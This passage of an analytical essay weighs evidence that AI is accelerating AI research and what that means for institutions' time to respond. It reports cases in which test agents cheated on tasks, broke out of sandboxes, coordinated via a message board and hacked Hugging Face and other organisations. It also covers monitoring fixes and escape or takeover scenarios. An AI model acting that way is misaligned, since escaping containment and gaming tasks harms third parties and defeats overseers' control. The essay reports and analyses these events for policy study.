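Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can properly check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also acknowledged that criticising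 redactions could affect its access to companies.

Anthropic's public account in August was slightly more reassuring than the private version of the same report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

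The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI, as one of its thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

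### Why doubled progress suggests tenfold labour

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which grows through both more training computation and better algorithms. She assumes that training computation keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms and computation each used to supply half a unit of progress a year, and total progress has doubled to two units, computation still supplies half a unit and algorithms must supply one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times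 as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, she assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In the standard economic formula for this case,

pace of algorithmic progress = *k* × *L*<sup>0.5</sup> × *C*<sup>0.5</sup>

where *L* is research labour, *C* is computing power for experiments and *k* is a constant. Quadrupling labour while *C* follows its old course only doubles the pace. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, AI has to multiply labour by between four and nine.

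Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. In the past, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide an ever larger boost to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks the boost might need to be about tenfold after several months. She does not derive this figure from the formula, and says it could be substantially higher or lower.

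She compares tenfold labour to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is far more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, which gives labour more weight, labour would have to grow only 2.7 to 4.8 times to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. With an exponent of 0.3, it would have to grow 10 to 39 times. The result depends just as much on the starting figure for acceleration. If the true acceleration were 1.4, AI caused all of it, and algorithms and computation contributed equally, algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast. With the original exponent of 0.5, labour would then have grown about 3.2 times, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

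Cotra notes that her answer is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. These polls are weak support for her answer. METR gave them little weight because staff had answered with little deliberation, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

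### What agents can finish alone

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

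| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures are difficult to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour. If agents instantly did 46% of a researcher's work and gave no help with the rest, the researcher would finish about 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require AI to cut the time the work takes by 90%. The true gain is probably larger than 1.9 times, because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish alone and let people run experiments they would not otherwise have tried. The figures also come from a different company. Still, they are a reason to place Cotra's tenfold estimate closer to the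 top of the plausible range than to the middle. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of research activity. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development", even though some of its researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a more general measure, the *time horizon*. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a time horizon of one hour therefore fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

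The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's original graph showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold during a two-year learning cycle. A rule that legislators began work on when models could do three days' work would then take effect when models could do about nine months' work.

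However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early part of the trend exaggerates how fast AI was improving, but the recent doublings do not.

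The tasks with long time horizons also have answers that a computer can check. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement, and AI did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next requires this kind of judgement, so it may be one of the last parts of AI research that people hand over to AI. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

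### How the forecasters changed their minds

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over all programming work at the start of 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The group has since compared the scenario with actual events and revised its forecasts several times.

| Date of update | Comparison with *AI 2027* | Forecast |
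|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace | Full automation of coding in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all authors) |

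The dates for coding are medians, which means that each forecaster thought an earlier date as likely as a later one.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were lagging behind their scenario on most numerical measures. For example, they had predicted that the best score on a well-known programming benchmark would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, had grown slightly faster than they expected. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff in their scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it by about another year.

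By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They were very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding before June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would not do so until after October 2070.

METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their minds within a week. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used it to estimate that AI alone was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. Every author now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human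 researchers than give up AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

These dates came from several methods. Keeping only the runs of the main model that matched METR's estimate gave a median date of February 2027, and adding a lower estimate for May 2026 moved the median later. A simple extrapolation of how good AI is at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027, even without further acceleration. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated pointed to late 2027, and its employees' reports of their productivity pointed to mid-2028.

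The model gave this result such a low probability that either the model or the measurement may be wrong. The authors mostly blame their model, but METR's range is wide enough that the measurement could be at fault. The authors' new forecasts and Cotra's calculation both rely heavily on the same redacted assessment, so their agreement adds little independent support. The last two extrapolations do not need METR's estimate, but they use data from the same company.

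### What this implies for the window

In February, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after the full automation of coding, and Lifland expected it after about two. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July 2027 and superintelligence follows after the same delays. Institutions would then have 20 months from November 2026 with Kokotajlo's delay, which is less than one two-year learning cycle, or 32 months with Lifland's, which is enough for one. Both figures are generous, because the delays were measured from the automation of coding, which would probably come before the automation of the rest of AI research.

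The window can also shrink without an explosion. If a decisive capability had been six years away in October 2026 at the old pace of progress, institutions would have had time for three rounds of learning. The table shows how each of METR's estimates would change both figures if the pace then stayed constant.

| Pace of progress | Time to the decisive capability | Complete two-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
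| 1 (old pace) | 6 years | 3 |
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 5.5 years | 2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 4.3 years | 2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 3.2 years | 1 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 2.1 years | 1 |

If progress instead started at twice the old pace and its speed doubled every six months, the six years of progress would take about 16 months, which is not enough time for even one round.

METR's data cannot show whether the pace of progress will stay constant or keep rising. Anthropic has had only one year of faster progress, and in that short a time a lasting shift to a higher rate looks much like the start of an explosion. The returns parameter *r*, which determines whether software progress can keep accelerating by itself, is still unknown. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the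 next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

One company's results are also weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Institutions' time to learn runs out when the first developer reaches a decisive capability, however slow the others are. The lower figure for all developers is therefore reassuring only if it means that METR overestimated Anthropic's own acceleration.

Another year of measurements would help show whether the pace is constant or rising. But if governments waited for them before acting, they would use up a third of the remaining time under METR's main estimate, and most of it if the pace were doubling every six months.

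## What could slow the acceleration or delay its effects?

Forecasts of a very short window assume that automated AI researchers rarely have to wait. But they might run short of chips for experiments, or some of the research might still need people. Even a superhuman AI researcher might have little power in the world until companies adopted its products or somebody built factories for its inventions. Such delays give institutions more time only if they postpone a decisive capability, so a delay that held back the economy but not the most dangerous AI system would help much less.

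### Experiments need chips

Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power. A company that replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI ones but adds no chips has no more computing power for experiments than before. How much this slows the company down depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements.

Researchers and chips could be substitutes in AI research, like excavators and labourers with shovels, since a builder can dig a trench with either. Or they could be complements, like lorries and drivers, since a haulage firm with ten of each gains almost nothing by hiring ninety more drivers. Extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or trying out ideas on small models, but not when an idea can only be shown to work on a large model.

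Economists measure how easily labour and chips can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows the factor by which total research effort grows when a company adds labour but no chips, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

| | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
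| σ = 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |
| σ = 1 (in between) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| σ = 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the computing and staffing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

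Their other version counts experiments instead of computing power. As models grow, a test on a nearly full-sized model needs more computation, so the same chips can run fewer tests. The price of such a test rose faster than wages, yet wages became a smaller share of the companies' research costs. This suggests the companies could not easily replace large experiments with extra staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A value below zero is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

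Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The raw version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed its result. Both versions use only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

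The choice greatly affects the length of the window. In the earlier example, software efficiency doubles ten times in seven and a half months, starting with a one-month doubling, but that example leaves out the need for experiments. If σ is 1 and chips matter as much as labour, the benefit of extra researchers (λ) falls by half and the ten doublings take about 20 months. The shortage of chips adds about a year in this case, but the total is still too short for a complete two-year learning cycle. If labour and experiments are perfect complements, extra researchers add nothing and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The ten doublings then take about 75 months, which is more than five years longer than in the original example and enough for three learning cycles.

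The 75 months are probably too many, because companies would buy more chips in that time. AI researchers might also get better than people at predicting from small experiments how large models will behave. A company that can learn what it needs from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one full-size experiment would use. Davidson and Houlden's forecast also already includes some allowance for fixed computing power.

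Recent experience is also evidence against perfect complements. If algorithms at Anthropic have been improving two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra estimates, extra labour must have helped without a matching increase in chips. But this doesn't rule out reaching a limit soon. With a σ of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour nearly doubles research effort, and further increases add almost nothing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on this question mixed, which seems right.

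Another source of delay, which Ord emphasises, is the time each trip around the loop takes. Suppose a training run lasts three months and yields at most a fourfold gain. Ten doublings then need five runs, which take 15 months unless companies shorten them. That is twice as long as in the example without this limit.

### Some research may still need people

If AI instantly does 90% of the work of AI research and people do the rest, the research can go at most ten times as fast. If people's share falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times, so it matters how quickly that share shrinks.

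Tadepalli models research tasks as complements and assumes that the share only people can do shrinks as the technology improves. In the example of ten doublings, the human share would cause no extra delay if it halved each time software doubled in efficiency. If it never shrank, it would have the same effect as a fixed number of experiments, and the doublings would take about 75 months.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects humans to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down, even after AI can do every task that people know how to specify. He points out that many software companies now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need engineers, release software moderately faster, and have yet to show clear benefits for users. He also warns that researchers who rely on similar AI models may end up with similar ideas,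 so that the field as a whole learns less even though each researcher produces more.

Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and he would rather have governments regulate AI research that runs without people than limit computing power. The delay would then last partly because people chose to keep it, but a company racing its competitors has a reason to end it.

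Experiments with AI agents give this view some support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly distinguishes engineering from ideas. He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but doubts it will produce models of a dramatically different kind.

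The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be closer to this view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still accepts that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But after watching AI's progress on problems with checkable answers, he concluded in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His argument is weakest for research whose value nobody can check quickly, which is where Narayanan's argument is strongest.

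### Naam and Erdil on the strength of the loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that on the best current data this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He draws on a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which better algorithms affect the search for further ones both directly and by producing more capable AI that can do more of the searching. A shortage of human labour, data or computing power (for training, experiments or running AI researchers) can weaken this feedback.

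Here, a loop "sustains itself" if each doubling takes no longer than the last. In the simplest model of such a loop, one with a tenth to a fifth of the strength needed to sustain itself makes each doubling take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about 29 to 49 years with a fixed stock of chips and no extra staff. Naam expects faster progress in practice because companies keep adding both, and he expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology.

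His estimate is far below Tadepalli's, which puts the central value just above the point where progress sustains itself. The gap between two serious attempts shows how poor the data are, and Naam asks for better data and says he could be wrong. One of his supporting arguments, made in September, was that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This doesn't refute his calculation, because progress can double once without becoming self-sustaining.

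Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a related doubt. He told Patel that he lacked enough evidence to be confident that AI could keep improving itself through many tenfold gains with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at no more than about 20%. Kokotajlo, who thinks such an explosion is more likely than not, replied that present weaknesses, such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data, would disappear fairly quickly once AI did the research.

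Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than it seems about how much time institutions will have. Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation would give institutions plenty of time, but his estimates also imply a chance of up to one in five that they won't complete even two learning cycles. The two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needed a plan either way.

### Wide adoption takes longer than invention

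Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will transform society slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but only as people learned to use them. They contrast this with treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Two decades would give institutions ten two-year cycles.

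The reasoning is that an invention has little effect until people build products from it, organisations rearrange their work around those products, and regulators allow them. Better AI speeds up only some of these steps. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. The slides recommend that governments make society more resilient and help useful AI to spread.

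In their latest statement, from November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues keep their central claim that the speed of human and organisational change is likely to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities do. But they also expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, plan regular tests for self-improving AI, and say that institutions need serious reform. Narayanan had already written in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. He doubts that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

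That may be true, but there could still be little time, because an AI system can be dangerous even if only the company that built it uses it. Unlike electricity, which took decades to matter, the atomic bomb changed the balance of power when one government had a handful. Paul Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance within a year concerned AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with or controlling it.

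In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly outdoes the greatest geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance of less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before that spread is complete. These are one person's guesses, but they show that slow adoption is compatible with a short window for institutions to learn.

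Slow adoption could even give institutions less to learn from. If few organisations use the newest AI systems, the public sees few of their failures, and the first survivable crisis may come late.

AI companies' revenue is one rough measure of adoption, and its growth could slow even while measured progress doubled. Narayanan's account of software suggests that AI can improve quickly at tasks a computer can check without becoming equally useful to customers, who then have little reason to pay more. Prices may also fall as competitors catch up, or a company may prefer to use its chips for research. According to a post reproduced in the introduction to Naam's essay, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company ranks AI that does AI research above models that sell. Investors may tolerate this for a while. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic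 sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November stock-market listing.

These explanations have opposite implications for governments. If customers find the new models no more useful, slower revenue growth is a sign that the benchmarks exaggerate progress. But if companies are keeping chips for their own research, the slowdown could accompany a rapid takeoff that outsiders can barely see. Governments cannot tell which is happening from revenue alone, but figures on how companies divide their chips between customers and research would help.

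### Does decisive power need factories?

An AI system could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be unable to defeat an army. To gain decisive power, it might also need new weapons, robots to replace human workers, or experiments in physical laboratories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats an "industrial explosion" separately from rapid progress in AI itself.

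Robots seem likely to lag behind software. In a conversation with Patel, Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, but that robots it controlled would only just be folding laundry at roughly human speed. An AI system that needed a robot workforce to survive without people would have to wait for much better robots and for factories to build them. If this took two years after the software explosion, the window would grow from seven and a half months to more than 31, enough for one complete learning cycle. Officials would also be able to see the construction sites.

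The delay could be far shorter if the system worked through existing people and equipment. It might steal money, break into computer networks, or persuade or pay people to do physical work. Loss of control might not require new hardware, since a system that copied itself beyond its developers' reach could run on existing computers. A lasting military lead is more likely to depend on factories, because a government must produce and deploy new weapons before they can change a war.

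Real-world trials would slow harmful uses less than beneficial ones. Clinical trials take years partly because regulators and doctors want to protect patients. Somebody developing a biological weapon doesn't have that concern, although the weapon might still fail without testing. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could make drug testing faster. Faster testing would help patients, but better simulations might also remove one of the delays an attacker faces.

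The delays can overlap, so adding them together can overstate the total. If the chip shortage causes a one-year delay and the factories take two years, the total is three years only if nobody starts building until the software is finished. Companies that expect powerful AI will order chips and prepare factories in advance. The delays from two shortages within the research also overlap, since people can make their remaining decisions while an experiment is running.

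### What the expert panel expects

Many experts expect a much longer wait than AI companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents forecast the arrival of a commercially available AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The milestone would count as reached when more than half of the panel agreed that such a system existed.

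The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The panel's short-term forecasts have proved too cautious. When the survey began on 20 April, the best AI model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The panel also answered before METR had measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

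A forecast of this milestone is a poor guide to how long institutions have to learn. An AI system could escape its developers without being for sale, cheap to run, or better than accountants, lawyers and teachers at their jobs. Governments that planned around 2050 could therefore run out of time decades early, even if the panel were exactly right.

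## How fast have governments and companies responded to AI incidents?

Nobody can know in advance how much time a fast takeoff would leave institutions to learn, but in 2026 people had a first chance to measure how long institutions take to learn from an AI incident. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. The incidents alarmed governments but did limited harm, so everyone involved could still change course.

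### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off to see the most they could do. The agents looked for a way to cheat instead of solving the problems as intended. They reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI attributes most of this to a research prototype it never meant to release, and the rest to its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents had worked together through a message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

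The agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a few accounts on other services. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. By then, the agents had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

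Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three cases of its own, which it had found by reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each case a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a different organisation's systems without permission. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, dates the cases to between April and July and attributes them to badly configured test environments. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the access.

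### Two months of missed warnings

OpenAI could have stopped its agents well before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system, shut it down, repaired the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents got back on the internet by another route, and three days later they began breaking into Hugging Face.

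OpenAI had made a small attempt to learn from the problem in early July, but it fixed the wrong thing. Its staff treated the problem as faulty software, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents were communicating with one another. A faster fix would not have helped, because the diagnosis was incomplete.

Recognition was faster after the breach. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a new alert, and told the public the next day. This took nine days from the start of the breach, or 55 days from the internal team's first sighting.

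OpenAI also had help from Hugging Face. Credentials that OpenAI's staff recovered matched ones that Hugging Face already knew were stolen, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. A victim that hadn't noticed the theft could not have supplied that evidence. If the dates in the OECD entry are correct, the earliest of Anthropic's cases went undisclosed for at least three months.

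### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked the cybersecurity test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped training and running the prototype. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach, it said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". It published a full technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the breach began.

OpenAI first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, but in that time it came to believe that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A misaligned model needs different training as well as the stronger isolation that would be enough to fix a security problem. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, however, denied that the agent had "gone rogue" and said it had simply cheated at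 a task it was given (in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*).

The company is now extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to research and testing. The monitors should alert staff within about 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the alert worked but people let the test continue.

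OpenAI calculates that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging but an easy test, because OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, and the next failure may look different.

Anthropic temporarily halted some AI training and strengthened its security, according to the OECD entry. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

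OpenAI made a similar announcement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators could recognize and diagnose incidents much faster, since they would not have to wait for a company to disclose them. Everyone else benefits less because of the limits on publication. Even "narrow" redactions can hide a lot, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed. Delays also do more harm when progress is fast. If a company replaces its best model every three months, a three-month delay means outsiders read about a model it has already replaced.

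Bank examiners also have government authority, while METR's staff depend on Anthropic's agreement and can't order it to stop a test. It is also unclear how much the summer's incidents contributed to these arrangements, because METR was working with AI companies before then.

### How governments used the powers they had

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The timing was lucky, since legislators had set that date years before.

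By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). A company that fails to reply, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

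OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The European Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests by mid-October, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Office's questions to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened its panel of 60 independent scientists for a special meeting on loss of control, the monitoring of models and self-improving AI.

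On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. So almost five months after the breach, the formal investigations had not begun.

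The Commission may also have limited authority over what happened. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the Act may not cover the prototype that OpenAI mainly blames. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report its incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

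If the exemption applies, the EU would need to change the law. The latest amendment took about eight months. At that speed, a change proposed in January 2027 would pass in September, about 14 months after the breach, and companies would then need time to comply. It could easily take longer, because it would add duties, whereas the latest amendment postponed them.

The Commission also needs more people who can test models. Virkkunen said in July that the EU would seek bids to expand its capacity to evaluate AI, and that it aimed to have the new capacity working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*).

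The US federal government acted before the public knew about any of these incidents. In the roughly five weeks up to mid-July, it twice restricted or delayed access to leading AI models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but such interventions don't amount to a lasting rule for testing. In September, the legislators behind several state AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which placed no new duties on anyone.

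### International statements and talks

On 21 September, 72 days after the breach began, 22 leaders and ministers used the incidents to argue for international control. Their joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore.

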